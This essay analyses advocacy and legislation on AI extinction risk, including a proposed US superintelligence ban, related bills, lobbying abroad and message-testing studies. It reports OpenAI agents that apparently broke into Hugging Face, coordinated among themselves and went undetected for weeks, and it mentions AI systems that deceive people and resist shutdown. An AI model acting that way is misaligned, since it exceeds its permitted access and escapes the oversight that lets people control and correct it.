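The pause would have the most immediate effect. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers systems whose training used at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the new department's head would adjust every year. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, above that threshold. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. The pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and had made its rules. Creating a cabinet department takes time, and a president who disliked the department could delay its staffing.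 But that would also prolong the pause, which the president would presumably dislike more.

The bill also restricts "precursor" capabilities, as ControlAI's policies do. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Some systems can already deceive people in tests, so much would depend on how regulators interpreted "deceive". Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

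People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with the violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty".

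### How the sponsors argued for it

The sponsors combined the two framings. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, begins by warning of machines that humans cannot control, then supports the warning with the July attack by OpenAI's agents. It quotes messages the agents sent one another, including "We should obey collective", and says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Casar complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

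The sponsors were blunter by the time they introduced the bill. "AI is an existential threat to humanity," Sanders said in a press release that appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. He told reporters he would rather be called an alarmist than be found "asleep at the wheel". But he also said that AI could cause a Chernobyl-scale disaster and that it endangered democracy and the financial system. Voters who doubted the extinction risk would still have had several reasons to support him.

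Some people who build AI supported the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was not speaking for his employer, said that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Advocates can now cite named insiders who back a particular bill, which they could not do with the 2023 statement.

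The Alliance for Secure AI, which works on both acute harms and existential risk, did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He objected to the ban as a remedy but wanted lawmakers to confront the risks of superintelligence "head-on". Casar said others, including people in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory pause in the US without an international agreement.

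It is hard to know how much advocates contributed to the bill. ControlAI had been briefing Congress for about a year and had circulated its own draft. That draft would let other AI development continue, whereas Sanders and Casar would pause much of it. The sponsors mostly cite the events of the summer and warnings from scientists and company leaders. ControlAI may have made the idea of a ban more familiar in congressional offices, but the July attack and the public warnings from insiders would probably have prompted some kind of bill anyway.

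### Where the bill stands

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, was among the original House sponsors. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither has become law.

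The sponsors wanted to make superintelligence an election issue. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The day after Democrats won both houses in November, Ansari called for the pause and the ban to top the party's agenda on "day 1". The Democrats' victory does not show that voters want a pause or a ban. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that most voters opposed AI data centres where they were on the ballot, but attributes their opposition partly to electricity bills and noise.

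The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They will then have friendlier committee chairs, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto anything that passed. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

### Republicans who use similar language

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, brought superintelligence into a federal bill in September 2025, a year before Sanders did. Under his bill, a federal programme would assess advanced systems, including any that might match or exceed human cognition and modify themselves to escape human control. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists one cosponsor from each party and no action beyond referral to committee.

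More Republicans joined such efforts after the July 2026 attack. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes three of the bills below. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes the fourth, on self-improving AI.

| House bill, 2026 | Republican | Democrat | What it would do |
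|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte | Lori Trahan | require audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nathaniel Moran | Ted Lieu | require developers to be able to suspend or shut down advanced systems |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Pat Harrigan | George Whitesides | monitor how well advanced systems can do AI research on their own |
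| Stop Rogue AI Act | Mike Lawler | Josh Gottheimer | have a federal standards body develop ways to find and control AI agents |

These Republicans have put their names to bills about loss of control, and Harrigan's is explicitly about superintelligence, so a Republican in Congress can now raise the subject. But the bills call for audits, monitoring and off switches, which a member could support without expecting AI to kill everyone. The bills also don't show that briefings about extinction worked, because the OpenAI attack gave members a recent event to respond to. In September a bipartisan group of ten House members cited incidents of that kind when they asked House leaders to speed up AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

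The Republican leadership has been less receptive. Vice President JD Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", which Miotti quotes as a sign of momentum. But Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

Trump has also made the word "superintelligence" ambiguous. In September he told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" makes it sound fake. An advocate who asks a Republican office to ban superintelligence may now seem to be asking for a ban on AI in general, so it would help to define the word in the first sentence.

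### Canada

ControlAI's best evidence that its method works abroad comes from Canada, where one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. That is around 11 a month, compared with an average of three or four meetings a month for each UK adviser. The comparison somewhat overstates Canada's advantage, because the UK advisers also had to maintain relationships with existing supporters and help draft amendments. Still, one person without a large organisation nearby could clearly get many Canadian politicians to hear the extinction argument.

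Miotti says ControlAI's work also led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence at the Canadian Parliament. He and a colleague testified. So did Connor Leahy, a co-author of *The Compendium*; the AI researcher David Krueger; Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute; and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president, Soares, had co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky the year before.

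A hearing gives an advocate much more than a private briefing does, because the testimony is public and members of several parties hear it together. This helps create the common knowledge that ControlAI wants. But the witnesses Miotti names mostly share his view of the danger, so we can infer from their presence that a committee was willing to listen, but little about how the argument fares against an expert who rejects it. The claim that ControlAI's work led to the hearings also comes from ControlAI itself, though it is plausible given how many members its employee had met.

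ControlAI has since begun a campaign in Canada to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It asked UK politicians for binding regulation first, so the Canadian campaign should eventually show whether politicians will accept the larger request for a prohibition without first being asked for regulation.

### What may not transfer from the UK

About half of ControlAI's supporters at Westminster are peers, who never face an election. A peer who signs a statement about extinction may face teasing from colleagues, but no election opponent can use the signature in a campaign. Every member of the US House stands for election every two years, and senators every six. Canada is closer to the UK, since its prime minister chooses the senators, who can serve until they are 75.

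Signing is also politically riskier in Washington. A Labour MP who signs ControlAI's statement is repeating a manifesto promise, but a Republican who signed the same text would be asking for something the president opposes. According to The Standard, one of Trump's executive orders rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models. Democrats are freer to sign, but they can't cite a promise from a president of their own party.

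Money matters more in American elections, too. UK law caps what parties and candidates can spend on a campaign. In the US, outside groups can spend unlimited amounts for or against a candidate, and in August 2025 AI investors and executives launched one of these groups, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. A member of Congress who takes up superintelligence therefore has much more reason than an MP to worry that such a group will pay for advertisements against them.

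Parties also have less control over legislators in the US than in the UK and Canada. Governments in the UK and Canada usually decide what their parliaments pass, so a campaign might succeed quickly if it convinced the prime minister. Members of Congress are more independent and can write serious bills with members of the other party. Persuading one of them therefore helps an advocate more, but the advocate needs to persuade many, and also needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

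The largest difference is probably where the AI companies are based. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are American, and Google owns DeepMind, which is based in London. A British or Canadian politician can support a ban on superintelligence at relatively little cost to the national economy. An American politician who did so would be restraining some of the country's most valuable companies, while Trump describes AI as a race with China and said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

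The companies' presence gives American advocates some advantages. Employees who fear what they are building can visit their own representatives as both constituents and experts, and a few have already endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. An American law would also bind most of the leading developers directly. This weakens the objection, raised in Britain, that companies subject to a kill switch could build the same systems elsewhere. In the US, that objection mainly concerns China.

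## Which message moves people in controlled tests?

None of the campaigns described so far tried two openings on similar groups of people, so nobody can separate the effect of the message from the other differences between campaigns. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read about either extinction or a harm such as job losses, then ask everyone the same questions. With random assignment, a clear difference in the answers probably comes from the text.

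Most of the available experiments tested members of the public, and different experiments measured different things. Some researchers asked people how likely they think a disaster is. Others asked how worried they are about it, what policy they support, or what they would do about it. An argument can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Which harms make people willing to act

Social Change Lab, a UK organisation that studies protest movements, wanted to know why so few people campaign about AI when so many tell pollsters that it worries them. It called this the "mobilization gap" in its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. The researchers planned to record both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

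A study published in March 2026 tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction, according to Transcend's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the scores on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest of all.

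The index is probably relative to the environmental argument, which scored exactly 100, so extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers were ready to act. If zero stands for people who read no argument, extinction had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harm. That could mean the environmental text made an extra 7 readers in 100 willing to act while the extinction text added one, or that the environmental text added 21 while the extinction text added three. The index doesn't show which, and the difference would matter a great deal to a campaigner.

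The order of the arguments in the middle is also less certain than the scores make it look. If each participant read one argument, only about 315 people read each. With groups of that size, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more in petition signing. An index built from several answers may be more sensitive, and the gap between 100 and 14 is so large that it is probably real.

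More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. That is reassuring, because people often tell a survey that they will act and then do nothing. But the figure covers all participants, so it does not show how many signed after reading about extinction.

The researchers also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. People were also more willing to act if the harm was happening now or if it threatened others, especially people they felt responsible for. These findings are weaker than the comparison between arguments because the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to feel angry. People who were already inclined to protest may get angry more easily.

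*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* finds the same pattern outside the survey. PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt work on the most advanced systems, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project was dropped. The comparison is not very fair, because signing a petition takes a minute and the people of that town had a local decision they could change. The London march also wasn't only about extinction. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, and that marchers often brought up data centres and water.

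### Jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and two colleagues tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches public attitudes to AI. Their co-authors work at Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The researchers believe the extinction risk is real and say early warnings of it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail, although they do have a strategy to promote.

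The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling reasons to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling.

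Messages about jobs came first and those about children second, while those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk had the lowest average score. The abstract says existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

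The method can rank the 18 messages but cannot show whether any of them works, because one would have come first even if all were useless. Each theme also had only three messages, a small sample of what an advocate might say. Much of the poor score for mental health came from one line: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme averaged about zero. Better writing might have raised the score for existential risk too, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

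Asking people what would move them is also risky. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by the communications consultancy Teneo, describes an experiment on arguments in favour of AI. About 2,000 UK adults read one of five short arguments or none, then said whether they supported wider use of AI. Of those who read that rules and safeguards could manage the risks, 63 per cent found the argument believable and 60 per cent found it relevant to them, but only 45 per cent supported wider use, the same as among people who had read nothing. Only the argument about better public services had a statistically significant effect, raising support to 56 per cent.

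Climate campaigners have run into the same problem. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, of more than 350,000 Facebook users. People had said that a gentle, polite message would motivate them, but according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better. The Americans who picked jobs as the most compelling theme might likewise be wrong about what would get them to write to Congress.

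There is a hint of this in the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, because they felt that retraining or protecting their position was their own responsibility. That may help explain why job loss scored only 58 in Social Change Lab's study but came first in the American one. The two studies also tested different messages, and each left out one of the other's strongest themes, or something close to it. The American participants saw no environmental messages, and Social Change Lab did not test the harm that AI companions might do to children.

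The studies do agree about extinction, which came last in two countries under two quite different methods. I see no strong reason to think both results are accidents.

But both studies measured the average person's response, and a campaign may need only a few very active people. ControlAI has many American subscribers who might write letters, but they are such a small share of the population that a random sample of 1,063 American adults would probably include at most one. An argument that doesn't move nearly everyone can still motivate a dedicated minority, and these experiments would hardly detect that effect.

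### Why extinction may be hard to act on

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological barriers. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people reminded of their own mortality become defensive and cling to their existing beliefs. A message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" could therefore get people's attention and then make them dismiss it.

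Second, people underestimate exponential growth, which multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period. Even highly educated people tend to make this mistake. Many forecasts of superintelligence depend on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, and someone who imagines steady progress will think these forecasts absurd.

The third is that people engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. A parent can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people know the idea only from films.

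All three are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from other subjects, such as cancer care and advertising. The paper says that applying the first and third to AI is an inference, and none of its experiments tested any of the three. The first also doesn't easily explain the paper's own data. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after the deaths of Adam Raine and of Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer. Those stories are also about death, yet people evidently wanted to read them. A defender could reply that the theory concerns a person's own death, not the death of a stranger's child.

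Nuclear weapons are an awkward case for the third barrier. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion although no such war had happened. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, a recognisably similar event in the past may be enough for people to take an unprecedented catastrophe seriously.

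### What happened after a real incident

A consultancy's focus groups came close to testing that idea by accident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, one in late July 2026 and one in August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which lines they like.

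The script began with present harms, then introduced catastrophic risks, then proposed regulation. In the first round, it supported its claims about catastrophic risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Before the second round, full details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real, and the consultancy reports "a sizable persuasive effect".

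This fits the third barrier much better than the first. The second script was at least as frightening as the first script, so a vivid incident should not have helped much if people had mainly been avoiding thoughts of death. They seem to have been unable to picture the danger.

The comparison is not a proper experiment, though, because Engagious did not randomly assign people to scripts and changed several things at once. The second script also admitted that the risk sounded like science fiction, and it dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed to persuade people because users did not think it was true of themselves. The summary does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect. Both scripts started with present harms, so the focus groups do not show how the Hugging Face story would have worked as an opening.

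Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on a list of famous names, as ControlAI does at the start of its briefings. But the focus-group script named only executives, and García Martínez's list also includes scientists such as Hinton. An American advocate who could name only executives might do better to cite the incident instead.

Engagious also found that participants in the first round supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If that holds more widely, an advocate who wants those laws does not need to convince people about extinction.

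### People who came to hear the argument

Some people change their minds about extinction risk when they hear the case in full. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared an audience's answers before and after an event on the subject at Harvard. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The attendees had chosen to come and were already unusually worried. Their median before the event was five times that of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think the speaker would like. It would be unwise to expect a 20-point rise from an audience that had come for something else.

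A legislator who accepts a ControlAI briefing is somewhere between these listeners and the people in a survey panel. The legislator has chosen to attend and can ask questions, but may have no opinion yet on whether AI could kill everyone. The survey experiments give people a few lines to read, which may weaken the extinction argument more than others because extinction takes longer to explain than job loss.

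### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 pause letter complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. If they are right, an advocate who opens with extinction does some damage to everyone who campaigns on those harms.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect of warnings about existential risk in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, people who encountered the warnings became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. People do not seem to have a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide between the two.

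This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, and it comes from by far the largest sample of any study of AI messages covered here. It also shows that an extinction message can have an effect. But critics also fear losing newspaper space, parliamentary time and what may be an advocate's only meeting. A minister who becomes worried about superintelligence may stay just as worried about biased hiring software but ask officials to work on superintelligence first. An experiment that measures people's concern cannot rule that out.

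### Worry is not the same as action

The results don't contradict each other because the studies measured different outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of catastrophe raised concern. The Harvard study measured belief, which also rose. Studies by Social Change Lab and by Trippenbach and colleagues examined action, and extinction messages ranked last.

British surveys from early 2026 show that the AI risks people worry about most can differ widely from those that move them to act. In February, Teneo asked the public to choose the most important drawback of AI from six options. The top choice, at 24 per cent, was that AI is developing faster than the rules to control it and may cause large-scale or irreversible harm that nobody can predict. AI's use of electricity and other resources came last, at 6 per cent. Social Change Lab's study found roughly the reverse order, with environmental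 harm at the top and extinction at the bottom. The comparison is loose because unpredictable large-scale harm is not the same as extinction, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

Transformer reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons to be the subject most likely to make people see AI as a threat, but not the most likely to make them act.

One plausible reason is that people can more easily see how to act against a local harm. Someone who thinks AI has a fair chance of killing everyone may tell a pollster that he supports a pause, yet do nothing because he can't see how anything he does would matter. Someone fighting a data centre planned for the end of her road may never have thought about superintelligence, but she knows who is responsible, when the council will decide and how she could win. In the United States, 71 per cent of people oppose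 having a data centre nearby, according to Transcend, compared with 53 per cent for a nuclear power plant.

General opinion polls mostly measure worry about AI and support for regulating it, and both are widespread. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which 57 per cent of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment. Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. But people who worry about a technology do not necessarily stop using it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports as its headline finding that half of Britons still use AI every week.

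AI also ranks low when people compare it with other problems, so voters who express strong opinions about it in a survey may not consider it when they vote. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents, unprompted, put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When asked about particular effects, 60 per cent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs.

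Sources disagree about whether public fear of AI has fallen. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Seismic Foundation for the claim that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, say that concern has held steady at around 60 per cent in various polls. The figures probably come from questions with different wording, so neither is good evidence that extinction warnings have backfired.

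These figures may be out of date. In September 2026, after Hubinger and others spoke publicly about the risk of extinction, Opinium polled UK adults for the radio station LBC. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of such warnings. Thirty-seven per cent wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until there are better safeguards, and another 18 per cent wanted development to stop altogether.

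That is some evidence that explicit warnings can change behaviour, contrary to what the earlier experiments might suggest. But people were reporting their own behaviour and reasons, which they may have got wrong, and legislators won't notice someone privately using a chatbot less often. It would be more useful to know whether the extinction argument would still score 14 if Social Change Lab repeated its experiment now. Participants read it before the Hugging Face attack, when loss of control was much easier to dismiss as a distant forecast.

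### What legislators find persuasive

None of these experiments randomly assigned legislators or their staff to hear about either extinction or present harms. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the advocates are choosing what to say to legislators.

Teneo has the most relevant survey. In January 2026, the polling company Yonder showed 102 MPs six arguments against increasing the use of AI in the UK and asked which would be most persuasive to MPs. The table compares their answers with the public's answers to a slightly different question, which asked for AI's most important drawback.

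| Argument | MPs: most persuasive to MPs | Public: most important drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps fraudsters, child abusers and hostile states | 31% | 22% |
| AI may do large-scale or irreversible harm that nobody can predict | 29% | 24% |
| AI will destroy middle-income jobs | 17% | 15% |
| AI threatens the creative industries | 10% | 13% |
| AI uses too much electricity and other resources | 8% | 6% |
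| AI enables surveillance and reproduces bias | 5% | 11% |

The first argument is close to a harm-first pitch, and the second resembles a cautious version of the extinction pitch. They are practically tied, since a gap of two percentage points among 102 MPs amounts to about two people. This result is more encouraging for advocates of the extinction framing than any from the experiments on willingness to act. But the second argument never mentions extinction or superintelligence, and an MP who chose it might have been thinking of a financial crash.

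The survey also asked MPs to predict what would persuade their colleagues. Such predictions can be badly wrong. García Martínez, for example, was wrongly warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Teneo asked 502 people who work in technology six questions about which arguments would work best with MPs or the public, and fewer than 2 per cent got more than half right. MPs presumably understand their colleagues better than technology workers do, but nobody has checked the MPs' predictions against what changes an MP's mind.

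Social Change Lab's most effective argument for getting the public to act, environmental harm, ranked second to last among MPs. An advocate who used it in a private meeting at Westminster might therefore fail to persuade the MP. The argument might still influence the MP indirectly if it brought a few hundred angry constituents to a public meeting. The public experiments are more useful for deciding how to raise pressure from constituents than how to open a briefing.

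Legislators may respond differently from the public for several reasons. They are used to spending time on dangers they have never experienced, such as nuclear war and pandemics, so the third barrier may matter less to them. They also have more power to act. A member of the public worried about superintelligence can sign a petition or write a letter, while an MP can question a minister the following week. Unlike anonymous survey respondents, however, MPs risk looking foolish in front of colleagues and voters.

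These differences may be real, since about half of the UK politicians ControlAI briefed signed its statement, even though the extinction message ranked last with the public. But the statement asked for binding regulation, and Engagious suggests people may support that whatever they think of the catastrophe.

A survey experiment would be a cheap way to start. If Yonder had given half of the 102 MPs it surveyed a text about extinction and the other half a text about fraud, it could have reliably detected only a difference in support for a bill of about 28 percentage points or more. Repeating the question in several surveys would lower that threshold, as long as each survey reached MPs who had not answered before. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, so researchers there could detect much smaller effects, and they could also test aides.

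## Which costs more credibility: stating extinction risk or holding it back?

The experiments measured what people thought or did soon after reading a message, so they could not show whether those people would trust the sender next time. This matters because an advocate usually needs the same legislator more than once. If the advocate says at once that AI could kill everyone, the legislator may stop listening in the first meeting. Talking about deepfakes instead may hold the legislator's attention, but the advocate may lose credibility later if a journalist or rival reveals the unstated fear of extinction.

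### Sounding outlandish

Many people find it absurd that software could kill everyone, and a legislator who takes an advocate for a crank will probably ignore everything else the advocate says. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that advocates cause part of this problem, because listeners treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He recommends naming the danger as plainly as any other serious threat.

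His evidence is the response to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. Soares admits that his evidence is partly filtered, since most of the elected officials they approached declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but at that point none would endorse it in public. They apparently feared that voters or colleagues would think they were cranks, though they did not think Soares was one. Since then, that fear has eased for at least a few politicians, as Sanders showed in September 2026.

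A confident manner can also put people off. A blogger had criticised one commenter on the post for treating strange beliefs as obvious in a talk. The commenter warned that listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. He still states his concerns plainly, but signals which parts he expects people to find harder to accept. Soares agreed that a speaker should take account of what the listener already believes.

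### Sounding like the companies

A listener who takes the extinction claim seriously may still wonder who gains from it, and may suspect that talk of superintelligence helps advertise AI companies' products. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticizes many leading proponents of AI for treating superintelligence as inevitable, and quotes Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI knows how to build AI with general human abilities. An advocate who warns that such systems are nearly here can seem to be repeating Altman's sales pitch.

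Some people also suspect that the warnings help large companies get rules that suit them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that political spending groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse AI safety "doomers" of promoting regulation that will favour Anthropic. Anthropic's early investors included some of the AI safety movement's most influential donors. The company has said that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

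An advocate who wants a ban on superintelligence has a good answer to both suspicions, because a ban would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from building what they hope to sell. An advocate who wants only safety reports has a weaker answer, because a large company can afford them more easily than a small competitor can. But even asking for a ban doesn't convince everyone. A writer for Spitfire News saw a Washington train carriage covered in advertisements for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, which argues that nobody should build superintelligence. She thought the advertisements did little to dispel the theory that predictions of extinction are reverse psychology on behalf of the big AI companies.

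### Making a claim that nobody can check yet

Advocates can show legislators the messages that a chatbot sent to a teenager, but they can't show them an extinction. Some respond that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because the loss would be so large. Another commenter on Soares's post warned that this reminds people of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. If only the size of the reward mattered, you would have to hand your wallet to anyone who promised enough. Most people sensibly learn to ignore arguments like this.

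Soares agrees that the tiny-chance argument does a lot of damage. He thinks hardly anyone who has studied the subject considers the chance tiny, so advocates should say what they believe. Other readers pointed out that he was exaggerating, because some informed sceptics put the risk at about 1 per cent. His advice works for advocates whose own estimate is high, but it is less useful to someone who thinks the chance is small and still wants a law.

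A better reply is to separate the parts of the claim that people can check from those they cannot. Researchers can test whether AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down, and anyone can read about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The claim that such behavior will lead to a superintelligence that overpowers humanity is still a forecast. Legislators already rely on forecasts when they make decisions about nuclear war. An advocate who admits which step is uncertain risks less credibility than one who claims to have proved it.

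### Crying wolf

In 2023, some people who feared extinction worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, they reasoned, then by 2028 the public would have seen many benefits from AI and some ordinary harms, but nothing close to extinction. The politicians who had spoken up in 2023 would look silly and might not want to speak up again as the real danger approached. Researchers who had complained about bias and surveillance would seem to have been right.

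Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if progress were slower, so people would still take the subject seriously. But after years of steady progress and of using helpful, apparently harmless systems, people might feel reassured and resent the campaigners who had tried to slow AI development.

Events have so far favoured the more relaxed view. With 2028 only about a year away, a British prime minister and several of the companies' own researchers are giving stronger warnings than most people heard in 2023. But some warnings now include dates, such as Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years. If the true chance is around 10 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that humanity survives and his warning looks foolish in 2036, even though his estimate was right. A successful ban would also make such warnings look foolish, because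 nobody could point to the disaster it had prevented.

Advocates can reduce this risk by saying that nobody knows the date and that the danger depends on what companies build. The people who raised the problem in 2023 also recommended working with researchers who study present harms rather than antagonising them. That seems sensible however soon the danger might arrive, since the two groups want some of the same things, such as outside testing and legal liability.

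### What holding back costs

Soares objects to advocates hiding their fear of extinction. He thinks that people notice dishonesty, that hiding the fear is probably unnecessary, that rules aimed at other harms won't stop superintelligence, and that there may be no time to introduce the subject gradually.

The objection about honesty also applies to misleading emphasis. If an advocate considers bioterrorism a secondary problem but presents it as the main one, the argument may seem slightly wrong to a listener for the same reasons the advocate considers it secondary. The listener may then conclude that the advocate is confused or hiding something, and either way a poor ally and an unreliable source of information.

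Soares describes a dinner with an elected official as part of his evidence that advocates don't need to hide their fear of extinction. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that he was much more worried about AI improving itself and wiping out humanity, which he thought could begin within three years. However, Soares cannot share all the details of such dinners, and some people have told him that officials may just be saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

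In *A case for courage*, Soares also blames caution for the failure of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Before that, he had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for tougher rules. He points out that Ted Cruz and JD Vance described AI regulation as a threat to new companies or to competition with China, and concludes that politicians never understood the bill as an attempt to prevent extinction. Requiring annual reports looks "fishy", he says, if the drafters believed that everyone might die.

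A friend of his who helped write the bill drew the opposite conclusion, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the evidence fits both views. He also understates the bill, which would have required much more than reports. But his question would be fair to ask about many weaker bills.

The post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, whose author has since changed some of his views, describes how holding back extinction risk might damage advocates' credibility later. Suppose advocates persuade legislators to restrict AI until companies can stop it from helping terrorists make biological weapons. The companies solve that problem and ask for permission to continue. The advocates must then explain that the country still can't have the benefits of AI, for a reason they knew from the start but never mentioned. A commenter thought this worry unrealistic,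 because people in politics constantly say things for reasons other than believing them. Legislators may well be used to that, but they still might not trust the same advocates when they make a second, much larger request.

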